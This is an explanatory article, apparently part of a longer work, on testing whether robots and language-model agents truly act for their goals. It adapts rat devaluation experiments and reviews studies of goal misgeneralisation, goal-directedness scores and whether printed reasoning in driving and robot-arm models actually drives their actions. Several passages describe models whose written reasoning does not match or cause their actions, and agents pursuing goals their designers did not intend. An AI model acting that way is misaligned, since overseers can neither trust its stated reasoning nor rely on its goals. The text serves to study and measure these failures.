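A robot can pass every control on its camera input and still not be acting to achieve its goal. Suppose the mug robot finds the mug in any position and any light. It may bring the mug because someone asked for it, or because training linked the sight of a mug to the movement of picking one up. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if the animal chooses it for its outcome, and habitual if a familiar situation triggers it regardless of the outcome's current value.

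Goal-directed and habitual actions look alike as long as the outcome stays desirable, so psychologists change the outcome and watch whether the action changes too. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* defines goal-directed behaviour by two such experiments. In contingency degradation, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food starts to receive the food whether or not it presses. If its behaviour is goal-directed, it then presses less. In outcome devaluation, the experimenter makes the food less attractive without changing how the lever works.

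### Outcome devaluation in rats

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported two experiments with hungry rats. Each had four steps:

1. Train the action. The rats learned to press a lever for one type of food. They also received another type that did not depend on pressing.
2. Lower the value of one food. The experimental group acquired an aversion to the food it had earned by pressing, and the control group acquired an aversion to the other food.
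3. Test without the outcome. The rats could press the lever again, but no food came. Psychologists call this an extinction test.
4. Check the aversions. A later test, in which pressing earned food again, confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

In both experiments, rats earned sucrose pellets. The experimenters gave some of the rats an aversion to the pellets by pairing eating them with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). In the extinction test, these rats pressed less than the control group did.

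The illness had followed eating, not pressing, so rats that pressed only in reaction to the sight of the lever should have kept pressing. To press less, a rat had to combine its knowledge that the lever produced these pellets with what it had since learned about the pellets. The control rats had also been ill and developed a new aversion, so a general effect of either cannot explain the difference between the groups.

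The extinction test has to leave out the food because even a habit weakens if its result is unpleasant. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, one group of rats kept pressing the lever at the normal rate during extinction despite an aversion to the food, but pressed less once the lever delivered the food again. A tester who ran only the test with food would have mistaken their habit for goal-directed behaviour. The same rats went to the food tray less often during extinction, which confirmed that they no longer valued the food.

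Rats don't always pass the devaluation test. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, their responses are sensitive to devaluation after moderate training but become insensitive after long training. A pass by an early version of a robot's policy is therefore weak evidence about a version trained for much longer.

### Translating the steps for an AI system

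| Step with rats | Version for the mug robot | Where the match is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Train the lever press | Use the trained policy that fetches the mug | A policy trained on demonstrations may never have received a reward |
| Make the food unpleasant | Change the reward for the mug, or state that the mug is no longer wanted | A finished policy usually doesn't receive its reward, and a statement is also a new instruction |
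| Give the control group an aversion to the other food | Devalue the bowl instead | Better than with rats, because both groups can be exact copies |
| Test with no food | End each run before delivery and stop all training | A language model can still pick up results from the text of earlier attempts |
| Check the aversion | Offer the mug and another item side by side | The robot may have no way of declining |

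Lowering the value is the hardest step to translate. During reinforcement learning, rewards shape the network's parameters, but the finished policy receives only observations and an instruction. If the tester sets the simulator's reward for the mug to zero without changing the policy, the robot will behave exactly as before, even if its network contains a planner. If training continues during the test, the robot may stop fetching the mug because fetching it is no longer rewarded. The extinction test was designed to avoid this problem. A closer match is to train the robot further in separate episodes where it encounters the mug without fetching it and receives a penalty. An exact copy of the original robot should go through the same episodes with the bowl.

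If a system understands language, testers can more easily tell it that the outcome has lost its value, as experimenters do with people. In *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, participants tilted a vending machine left or right with a joystick to get two different outcomes. They had to answer six questions in a row correctly about which tilt produced which outcome. The experimenters then told them that one outcome was worth fewer credits and let them choose without feedback. A tester can copy both the quiz and the missing feedback. The quiz is useful because a robot that doesn't know what its action produces can't adjust when the outcome's value changes.

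Telling a system about a change can have different effects from letting it experience the change. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, distinguish states that arise from a description in the input from those that arise from the consequences of a machine's own actions. They cite an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which people learned to fear a face by receiving a shock, by watching someone else receive one, or by being told about it. All three groups responded when they could see the face clearly. When it appeared too briefly for conscious perception, the people who had only been told did not respond. A language model's training text also contains many stories in which people stop fetching things that nobody wants, so its answer may continue such a story and show little about how it would act after experiencing the loss of value.

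An animal or robot can also follow a cue correctly without pursuing the outcome of its action. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which of two levers to press for each of two signals. Some then acquired an aversion to the sucrose pellets, but all the rats still chose the right lever for each signal, and those with the aversion pressed about as much as the others. A robot that brings the mug when told "mug" and the bowl when told "bowl" might have two habits, each with its own trigger. Such a robot meets the standard of goal dependence set out earlier, because its action varies with the instruction, but it would fail a devaluation test.

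If an action has several steps, the tester should score each one. In an experiment by Balleine and colleagues, thirsty rats had to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. After a single illness, the rats performed the second action less often, but not the first. The first action declined only in rats that had tasted the sucrose again before the test. Devaluation might similarly change whether the mug robot grips the mug but not whether it drives to the counter. A score based only on the drive would not show the effect.

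Even a clear pass doesn't prove that the system plans. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that a simpler mechanism, the successor representation, can also account for the classic devaluation results. It stores, for each situation s, how often each later situation s′ can be expected to follow. The value of s is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

where M is the stored expectation, R is the reward in each later situation, and the sum runs over all of them. If the mug's reward drops to zero, the value of driving to the counter drops as well, without the system working out any steps. To separate this mechanism from planning, the tester can change what an action leads to instead of what the result is worth. For instance, the tester could let the robot discover, starting from the far side, that the left-hand door now opens onto the pantry instead of the kitchen. A planner can use this fact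 at once when it next stands in the hall, but stored expectations about the left-hand door would be out of date.

### Controls for systems that take instructions

Most current robots and language agents receive their goal as text, so the tester can change it without retraining. The controls below use a mug and a bowl on the same counter. The last one adapts contingency degradation.

| Control | Change | A robot that acts for the goal | A robot that repeats a trained response |
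|---|---|---|---|
| New goal | Ask for the bowl in the same scene | Brings the bowl | Brings the mug |
| Goal removed | Send "wait" instead of a request | Stays where it is | Brings the mug |
| Goal unreachable | Lock the mug behind a glass door | Looks for a way round, then stops or reports the problem | Keeps reaching at the glass |
| Useless goal-like object | Leave the cabinet key on the counter with the cabinet already open | Ignores the key | Picks up the key |
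| Goal already met | Put the mug on the tray before the run | Leaves it there | Goes to the counter for another mug |

Giving the robot a new goal provides the strongest evidence because a robot driven by its goal should respond with a particular movement. In several of the other controls, such a robot should do nothing, but a robot that has crashed or doesn't recognise the scene may also do nothing. The tester should therefore run those controls alongside ordinary requests that the robot is known to carry out.

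The test with an unreachable goal is the hardest to score. A robot behaves poorly if it gives up too early or never stops reaching at the glass, but a goal-directed robot might well try the door several times. Whether it changes its approach between attempts matters more than how many attempts it makes. The tester should also set a limit on search time beforehand.

Removing the goal, like blanking a camera, can give the system unfamiliar input. If a policy was trained only on successful demonstrations, its training included no examples where the right action was to stay still, so it may move even without an instruction. The result of this control therefore depends partly on the training data, but the control is still useful for finding out which action the scene triggers by itself.

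The new-goal control is also weaker if both requests come from the training set, because the robot may have memorised one movement for each sentence. Some robot arms do go to where the named object stood during training. If the tester moves both objects and rewords the request, memorised movements are much less likely to succeed.

### When the scene gives the instruction away

The new-goal control needs a scene in which more than one goal is plausible, and many standard benchmarks don't include such scenes. *LangForce* reports three experiments, including the RoboCasa comparison described earlier and a repeat of that comparison on the four parts of LIBERO.

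| Test set | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the Object, Spatial and Long parts of LIBERO, each scene has only one task. In LIBERO Goal, the same arrangement of bowls, stove and drawer can come with the instruction "put bowl in drawer" or "put bowl on stove", so a model that never receives the instruction can't reliably choose the right task.

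*LangForce* explains the pattern with an inequality from information theory. Let v be the scene, l the instruction and a the action. Then

I(l; a | v) = H(l | v) − H(l | a, v) ≤ H(l | v)

The left side measures how much information the instruction and the action give about each other once the scene is known. H(l | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction after seeing the scene. If each scene appears with only one instruction, this uncertainty is zero, and the demonstrations contain no evidence that the words matter. If two instructions are equally common in the same scene, the uncertainty is one bit, and a model can learn the difference from the demonstrations.

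The small gap on RoboCasa therefore shows that a robot can complete these tasks about as often without being told what to do. It doesn't show whether the full model, which is a separate network, uses its instructions. The comparison shows only that standard models could ignore language with little loss of success, although *LangForce* describes them as often doing so. On LIBERO Goal, the full model must have used its instructions, because it succeeded almost ten times as often as the model without them.

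The remaining experiment shows why a good fit to training data is poor evidence that the goal drives the action. The researchers trained the models on two large sets of real robot recordings, and the model without instructions reached a training error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the full model. Yet the model without instructions succeeded in almost none of its runs in SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark with different-looking scenes. The unfamiliar images don't fully explain this, because a standard model of the same type with instructions averaged 55.2% there.

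### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these controls with an examination of the model's internals. The agent, OpenAI's open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square in a grid by moving up, down, left or right, one step at a time.

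The researchers wrote each grid as text, with one token (the unit of text that a language model processes) for each cell. The agent received the whole grid, so it didn't have to explore or remember anything. They chose this design partly because language agents, including leading models, had performed poorly when they could see only part of a grid, for example by backtracking needlessly. Because the agent received text, the study tests goals but gives no evidence about sensory input.

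The 300 grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and from open rooms to mazes, and the agent tried each one ten times. A search algorithm calculated the shortest routes, and the researchers counted a move as correct if it lay on any of them. Accuracy fell as the grids grew larger. It also fell as they became more crowded with walls, from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in full mazes.

To check that the agent wasn't relying on accidental features of the layout, the researchers reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes affects the difficulty. An agent with a habit of heading right would do worse on some of the altered grids, but GPT-OSS-20B showed no statistically significant difference on any measure. This is good evidence against a strong directional habit, but it doesn't rule out a weak one.

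The agent did less well with an object that only looked useful. In one set of grids, the agent had to collect a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them. Of the moves off the shortest routes, 75% went towards the key. For comparison, about half of the possible moves in an open grid bring an agent closer to any given cell.

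In another set, two routes to the goal were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with the 50% expected from an agent with no preference. An agent might favour that side even without a key, so it is fairer to compare this rate with how often the agent took the same route in the matched grid without a key. The agent succeeded in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference too small to show that the key reduced success.

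Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned from games and other text that keys lead to progress, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. That is plausible, but the prompt also explained the symbol for the key, which may have made the key seem relevant. Replacing the key with a meaningless object, explained at the same length, would help distinguish between these two explanations.

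### What the probes recovered

A probe is a small classifier trained to extract information from a model's internal activations. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to identify what a grid cell contained, using GPT-OSS-20B's activations and the cell's coordinates. Applying a probe to every cell produces a map of the grid as the activations encode it.

A probe with one hidden layer identified about 70% of cells correctly, and up to 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids, where a simpler linear probe identified only 39.1%. The probe usually labelled the true goal as a goal, but it gave neighbouring cells the same label and often missed walls. Its predicted position for the goal or the agent was off by less than two cells on average. After the model had written out its reasoning, the probe's accuracy dropped from 75% to 60%.

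The researchers then checked whether the agent's mistakes would have been correct on its own map of the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were correct on the decoded one. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The figure needs a baseline, because a wrong move can match an inaccurate map by chance. One or two of the four moves are usually correct in an open grid, so something like a quarter to a half of the mistakes might be correct on a map with the goal in an arbitrary place.

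The decoded map also seems to differ slightly from the one the agent used. Over all moves, the real grid predicted the agent's behaviour better than the decoded one. On 7 × 7 grids, for instance, 97.3% of moves were correct on the real grid and 90.1% on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred map to a single goal position. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid. Part of that improvement is automatic, though, because each extra candidate makes more moves count as correct.

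Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once from its activations. It got the next move right 66.5% of the time using activations from after the model's reasoning, compared with 41.5% using those from before. For longer sequences, the activations from before the reasoning were more informative, giving the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. However, routes often continue in a straight line, so always guessing the same move would be a harder baseline to beat than random guessing.

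A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model used what the probes found, Arghal and colleagues replaced its activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's choice of move only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, at either the grid's tokens or the token just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations at the grid's tokens is close to giving the model a different grid. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. The researchers call these experiments preliminary and leave open whether the map the probes found influences the model's moves.

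### Two goals that fit the same training

A system can be fully goal-directed and still pursue a goal its designer didn't intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the system acts competently in a new environment. It can happen when two goals would have produced the same behaviour throughout training. If a coin always lies at the end of a game level, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that heads for the end will earn the same rewards. A tester can tell which agent training produced only by moving the coin. The T-maze agent that followed the floor instead of the pill had learned from a similar coincidence.

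In a 2022 experiment, Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent generally went to the gem, so it seemed to have learned to pursue colour rather than shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this result by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. They found that when the game in the original test shrank its picture for the agent, the line disappeared about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. An agent might therefore have chosen the gem because it couldn't see the line. After they redrew the objects to remove this difference, their first agent still preferred the gem.

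They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the mazes it trains on. Most of the agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred the line, although the training had been the same.

The likely explanation is how the agents receive colour. A digital image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent could learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. An agent that used the green channel would go for a green line, while one that used the red channel would ignore it. An agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore largely a preference for one channel, which arose more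 or less by chance during training.

A tester who had listed only "colour" and "shape" as possible goals would have missed this. Arghal and colleagues cite proofs that there are strict limits on which goals an observer can infer from behaviour, but here testing with more varied objects was enough to reveal a better explanation. If every mug in the mug robot's training was white, the tester should offer it a blue mug beside a white bowl, then repeat the test with other colours.

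A result also may not hold for an agent trained with a different random seed. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem over a yellow line. If a developer retrains the mug robot with the same data and code, the new version may perform equally well in familiar kitchens but prefer something else in unfamiliar ones, so the tester has to run the goal controls again.

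### Weak ability or weak goal

An agent that fails to reach its goal may lack the ability. A robot with a clumsy gripper can drop every mug it is asked for and have a success rate similar to that of a robot that ignores requests. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore measured ability separately from preference. Their trained agents needed about four steps to reach an object and a random agent needed 96, so a short run showed that an agent could still navigate. They also found that an agent stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the real goal, so they treated choosing an object first in 80% of runs as a full preference.

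Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, built ability into the measure itself. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

Each R is an average result on the task. R_actual is what the agent achieved, R_random is what random choices would achieve, and R_able is what the agent could achieve if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means the agent made full use of its abilities, even if it failed at the task. A score of 0 means it did no better than chance, and a score above 1 means the tester underestimated its abilities.

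R_able is the difficult term to estimate, and Everitt and colleagues do it by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, a language model has to choose two blocks and build the tallest possible tower from them. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of this size and always picks the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.

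Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 9 centimetres tall. The possible two-block towers are 14, 15 and 17 centimetres tall, so choosing at random gives an average of 15.3. If the simulated builder averages 16.8 and the model averages 16.2, they beat random choice by 1.5 and 0.9 centimetres. The model's score is 0.9/1.5, or about 0.6. Its measurements in the separate test were accurate enough for it to have built taller towers than it did.

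Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, all now superseded. Most did not fully use their abilities, and they often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only a little.

A model with a strong goal could still score low, because combining several skills may be a skill in itself, which separate tests of the parts would not detect. The researchers treat the shortfall as a failure to use existing abilities and report that it differs from the general decline in performance over long contexts. They also excluded runs in which a model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. These runs came mainly from smaller models, and excluding them may have raised their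 scores if the models had lost track of the goal.

The same method works for the mug robot. Suppose it reaches the mug in 90% of runs when that is its only task, and grips a mug placed in front of it in 60%. If the two abilities are independent, it should complete the whole task in about 54% of runs. Assuming random movement never succeeds, a robot that completes the task in 50% of runs scores about 0.93 and is using nearly all the ability it has. One that completes it in 18% scores 0.33, and poor gripping alone can't explain a score that low.

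However, a system acting from habit can score as well as one pursuing a goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in another of their measures, which counts how many times a model chooses to measure a block. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, so a high count may reflect repetition rather than persistence. Likewise, a robot that fetches the mug whatever anyone tells it would score close to 1 on "fetch the mug". The tester should therefore also calculate the score for requests that conflict with the habit, such as asking for the bowl when the mug is beside it.

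## Checking that the claimed intermediate steps drive the action

If a robot brings whichever object the instruction names, wherever that object stands, its actions depend on both its camera and its goal. Its developer may also claim that the robot described the scene, made a plan and followed it. Many systems now print a description and a plan before they move. A robot asked for a mug might print "A mug stands to the left of the kettle. Next: grip the mug" and then grip the mug, which looks like direct evidence that it completed all three steps.

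The written reasoning and the movement could also match because the network derived each separately from the same camera image. Engineers usually train these systems on demonstrations that include written reasoning, and reward the network for reproducing both the words and the movement. A network can do this well by learning to produce each from the image independently. The reasoning in the training data is sometimes itself a rationalisation. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) uses driving data in which a Gemini model was shown the path the human driver went on to take, then wrote a justification for it under instructions not to mention the path.

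Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produced the action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, learning to write scene descriptions might teach a network to recognise objects better, even if the description it writes doesn't affect its next movement.

### Mediation and the overwrite test

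Faithful reasoning requires mediation, so the printed steps have to lie on the way from the image to the action. Foutter and colleagues formalise this for a driving model that prints three steps between an observation o and an action a. Step z₁ describes the scene, z₂ justifies a move, and z₃ names a manoeuvre from a fixed list, such as "lane keeping" or "turn right". The action is a series of waypoints for the next six seconds. For any such system, the probability of a particular set of steps and action is

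p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁, o) · p(z₃ | z₁, z₂, o) · p(a | z₁, z₂, z₃, o)

The observation appears in every term, so the network may consult the image at any point, including when it chooses the path. A strictly faithful system would follow a simpler chain:

p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

Here the image affects only the scene description, and everything later depends only on the step before it.

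A tester can tell the two apart by overwriting a step and watching the action. If the tester replaces the manoeuvre with z′, the strict chain predicts

p(a | do(z₃ = z′), o, z₁, z₂) = p(a | z′)

The notation do(…) means that the tester set the step instead of waiting for a run in which the system happened to write it. The right-hand side omits the image and the earlier steps because they should have no further influence. If the tester overwrites an earlier step, the system has to write the later steps again before it acts.

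Foutter and colleagues consider this test impractical as a training objective, so they also define a score that needs only the finished printout and path. A judge looks at five pairs and gives each a 1 if the second member fits the first, or a 0 if it doesn't:

F = R(o, z₁) · R(z₁, z₂) · R(z₂, z₃) · R(z₃, a) · R(z₂, a)

The score is a product, so one mismatch makes it zero. The last pair compares the path directly with the justification because a path can fit a vague label such as "speed adaptation" and still contradict the stated reason.

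They then prove that every printout from a strictly faithful system scores 1 if the judge never errs. But a system can also score 1 by writing a perfectly consistent printout while computing its path without using that text. A high score therefore can't establish that the steps drove the action.

A low score is also less conclusive than the proposition implies, because the proof assumes that in a faithful system each step makes sense given the one before. Suppose a car turns right whenever it writes "turn left". Its text completely controls its path, so it would pass the overwrite test as defined in the equation, yet the judge would mark the manoeuvre and the path as inconsistent. A mismatch therefore shows a fault in the chain, but the step may still influence the next one in the wrong way.

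### A fallen tree

Foutter and colleagues illustrate faithfulness with the example of a tree fallen across the car's lane. Suppose the model prints that a tree blocks the lane, that the next lane is clear and that the centre line is dashed. It then gives the obstruction as the reason to move over, names the manoeuvre "lane change left", and produces a path that curves left. All five pairs are consistent, so the faithfulness score is 1.

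Three different systems could have produced this result. One takes its path only from the printed manoeuvre. Another works out the path from the image and writes the text alongside. A third uses the printed manoeuvre but also checks the image.

| Test | Path from text only | Path from image only | Path from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree present, text untouched | Changes lane | Changes lane | Changes lane |
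| Tree removed from the image | Stays in lane | Stays in lane | Stays in lane |
| Tree present, manoeuvre overwritten with "lane keeping" | Hits the tree | Changes lane | May brake or change lane |
| Tree removed, manoeuvre overwritten with "lane change left" | Changes lane | Stays in lane | Probably changes lane |

Foutter and colleagues say that a faithful policy should continue straight if the tree is gone. That requirement is fair, but only overwriting the manoeuvres can distinguish the three systems. Removing the tree changes the image, and both the text and the path may derive from the image.

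The third test also shows why the strict chain is too strong a standard for good driving. A person who decided to stay in lane and then noticed a tree would change the decision. A car that did the same would fail under the equation, because the image would have influenced its path after the manoeuvre was set.

"Lane change left" doesn't specify where the lane lies, how wide it is or whether the road bends. A planner that received only those words would have to draw its path from the same distribution on every road. Any usable system has to look at the scene again to turn a short label into waypoints, so the strict chain is more useful as an extreme case than as a standard that systems must meet.

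A more useful test is to hold the image fixed, overwrite a step, and measure how far the action moves in the direction the new step specifies. The new step should be one the scene permits, as in the last row of the table. If the new step would send the car into a tree and the system doesn't follow it, the tester learns little about whether the system normally follows its own plan.

### An overwrite test on a robot arm

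Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, ran such a test on DeepThinkVLA, a robot policy that writes a short passage of reasoning before every ten movements. They used the ten tasks of LIBERO Goal, in which the policy can't infer the instruction from the scene. They replaced the name of an object wherever it occurred in the instruction, the reasoning, or both, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 episodes in each condition.

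| Instruction | Reasoning | Success compared with clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0 |
| Correct | Object names swapped | −20.8 points |
| Object names swapped | Written from the swapped instruction | −85.8 points |
| Object names swapped | Correct reasoning inserted | −38.0 points |

The strongest evidence is the comparison between the last two rows, which the researchers had preregistered. Both conditions used the same wrong instruction and the same starting positions. Inserting the correct reasoning recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 lost points, and results changed in the predicted direction on all ten tasks. The policy itself wrote the inserted text when given the correct instruction and the current image, so the correct goal could influence the arm only through that text.

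A fall in success after a bad edit is weaker evidence, because most of the replacement names refer to objects that are not in the scene and the edited text may just have confused the policy. Confusion can't explain why a robot given a wrong instruction begins to do the right task.

However, the recovery was only partial, and the remaining gap was larger than the 5 to 15 points the researchers had predicted. This is most likely because the policy also reads the instruction directly when it chooses its movements. Part of the gap may also come from the method of inserting text. Trinh and colleagues checked this method in a single state, where reinserting the policy's own reasoning shifted the first movement by up to about a quarter of its largest component. They did not measure the effect on success.

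The experiment supports the claim that the arm gets its goal from the written reasoning. It doesn't show that the robot relies on the text to perceive the scene, because the movement stage had access to the image throughout. The reasoning about the stove also gave the stove's position. To test whether the position mattered, a tester would have to change "right-middle" to "left-middle" and keep the object's name the same.

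Reasoning text influences actions differently in other policies. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment in which the policy GraspVLA received reasoning for one task and an instruction for another. It completed the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the task in the instruction. They also cite a test of the original embodied chain-of-thought policy, a robot model trained to reason in text before each action. When people corrected its reasoning once per run, success on its hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. A tester therefore has to measure the text's influence in each system and can't infer it from the text coming before the action.

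### Better driving without better reasoning

Foutter and colleagues asked whether better driving paths come with better reasoning. They ran two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, on 200 recorded scenes. An annotator judged whether the two versions' written reasoning differed in substance and whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The researchers separately recorded which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

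Sideways accuracy improved most reliably in scenes where the annotator preferred the later model's reasoning. But the later model often had the better path even when its reasoning was unchanged or worse, or when neither model's stated reasoning fitted the scene. The researchers reasonably call the link between reasoning and path "inconclusive".

We would expect this pattern if the text did not influence the path, but a faithful system could also produce it. Reinforcement learning may have improved only the last stage, so that the same words "lane change left" now produce a smoother and better-timed path. The 200 scenes were also split among six categories, leaving few in some of them, and nobody overwrote the text to test whether the path would change.

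The researchers then trained their own planner with different rewards. One reward came from Pinocchio, a critic model they had trained to judge the five pairs. The table gives results for about 20,000 scenes from Germany, a country not in the training data.

| Training | Average path error | Description fits image | Manoeuvre fits justification | Path fits manoeuvre | Overall consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
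| Imitation only | 6.12 | 48.0% | 95.1% | 60.1% | 27.7% |
| With a reward for accurate paths | 4.17 | 51.7% | 95.5% | 73.6% | 43.4% |
| With the critic's reward as well | 4.32 | 69.2% | 97.3% | 82.5% | 61.4% |

Even the first version's manoeuvres nearly always followed from its justifications, but its scene descriptions matched the image less than half the time. A reader who checks only whether the text is internally consistent would miss the errors in the descriptions.

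Rewarding accurate paths raised overall consistency by almost 16 points, with no reward for reasoning. Much of that gain came from paths that matched the manoeuvre stated in the text more often, which can happen just because the paths improved. A consistency score can therefore rise for reasons unrelated to whether the text drives the path.

The critic's reward raised consistency further, though partly by Gemini's own standard, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had labelled the examples used to train the critic and the researchers also used Gemini to score the finished planners. They checked Gemini against four people on 100 printouts, and it agreed with the majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair.

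### Hazards painted into the scene

For a harder test, Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add hazards to 66 of the German scenes, such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle or a falling cyclist. They then used Gemini to assess whether the reasoning and the path were each appropriate to the hazard, and whether they were consistent with each other.

| Model | Reasoning responds | Path responds | Both, and linked |
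|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the critic | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained for accurate paths only | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

In one scene with a cyclist, the planner trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down but then planned to speed up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield, but steered without braking. The planner trained with the critic wrote that it would slow down and planned to brake.

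The researchers report that their planner did 1.6 times as well as Alpamayo on the strictest measure. Their planner passed in five scenes and Alpamayo in three, far too few to establish a difference. The separate counts for path and reasoning are more informative. The critic-trained planner's path responded appropriately in 21 scenes and its reasoning in 12, so in at least nine scenes the path responded appropriately but the reasoning did not. If Gemini judged those scenes correctly, the image must have affected the path through something other than sound printed reasoning.

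If the two responses were unrelated, 12 cases of one and 21 of the other in 66 scenes would overlap in about four scenes (12 × 21 / 66). The observed figure of five is only slightly higher, but it comes from the strictest measure, which also required a link between the responses, so the plain overlap may have been larger. Foutter and colleagues advise reading these results only as a rough signal because none of the models had trained on AI-generated images. The test was also open-loop.

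### Cutting the reasoning short

If a system writes its steps in order, the tester can interrupt it and demand an action early. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, did this with a robot policy that writes out the task, a plan, the current subtask, a movement and the visible objects before acting. They let it complete only the first i steps, forced it to choose an action A_i, and compared this with the action A it chose after all the steps:

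AF_i = ‖A_i − A‖₁

The bars mean the distance between the two actions, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their corresponding numbers. If the full reasoning leads to a movement of 0.10 forward and 0.05 to the left, and the shortened reasoning leads to 0.10 forward and 0.02 to the left, the distance is 0.03. Duan and colleagues take a larger distance to mean that the action depends more on the missing steps, and so that the reasoning is more faithful.

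The researchers developed a faster version of the policy that reuses reasoning from the previous moment, and checked whether the reasoning text was still connected to the action. Over 1,000 time steps in LIBERO, the distances for most steps were about the same as for the original policy. They were generally smaller for a still faster version, which acts without waiting for its latest reasoning. Yet that version succeeded in 77.5% of simulated tasks, compared with 70.3% for the original, so success did not track this measure of faithfulness.

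The distance was notably low when the reasoning was left out entirely. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the policy having been developed from a model that acted without reasoning. Their explanation is plausible, but it exposes a weakness in the measure. If the reasoning steered the action, leaving all of it out should generally change the action most. Cutting the reasoning off halfway gives the policy an unfamiliar, unfinished text, which may itself cause some of the shift, much as blurred images harmed a driving model more than no images did.

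The measure also does not record direction, so a shift of 0.03 counts the same whether the arm moves towards the object in the missing step or away from it. A tester could improve the measure by replacing the rest of the reasoning with a complete but different plan and predicting where the arm should go.

### Comparing the plan with what happened

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) judge whether a robot's actions are faithful to its written plan by their outcome. If the robot writes that it will pick up the soup, the soup should end up in its gripper. They found that the written plans were often more reliable than the movements. On familiar tasks, the model trained on their smallest dataset always planned correctly, and most failures came from movements that did not carry out the plan.

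The SEAL method samples ten possible movement sequences for each written plan and plays them out in copies of the simulator. GPT-4o compares an image of each predicted outcome with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes. SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. After a change of camera angle and background, its success rate fell to 45%, more than 17 percentage points above that of the next-best method.

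A match between plan and outcome is useful to people who rely on the robot, but it doesn't show that the plan produced the movement. Selecting among samples for a match makes it even weaker evidence. Suppose a policy ignored its plan and reached for the soup or the butter with equal probability. At least one of ten samples would match the plan 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.5¹⁰), and a perfect judge would select it.

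In the combined system, though, the plan influences the action, because GPT-4o uses it to choose the movement. A developer could therefore truthfully claim that SEAL acts on its written plan without knowing whether the underlying policy does. Testing the policy requires turning off the selection and scoring a single sequence per plan, preferably after overwriting the plan. With or without selection, the result depends on the model used as the judge, and Wu and colleagues note that such models can misjudge fine contact between gripper and object.

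### Comparing stated beliefs with movement

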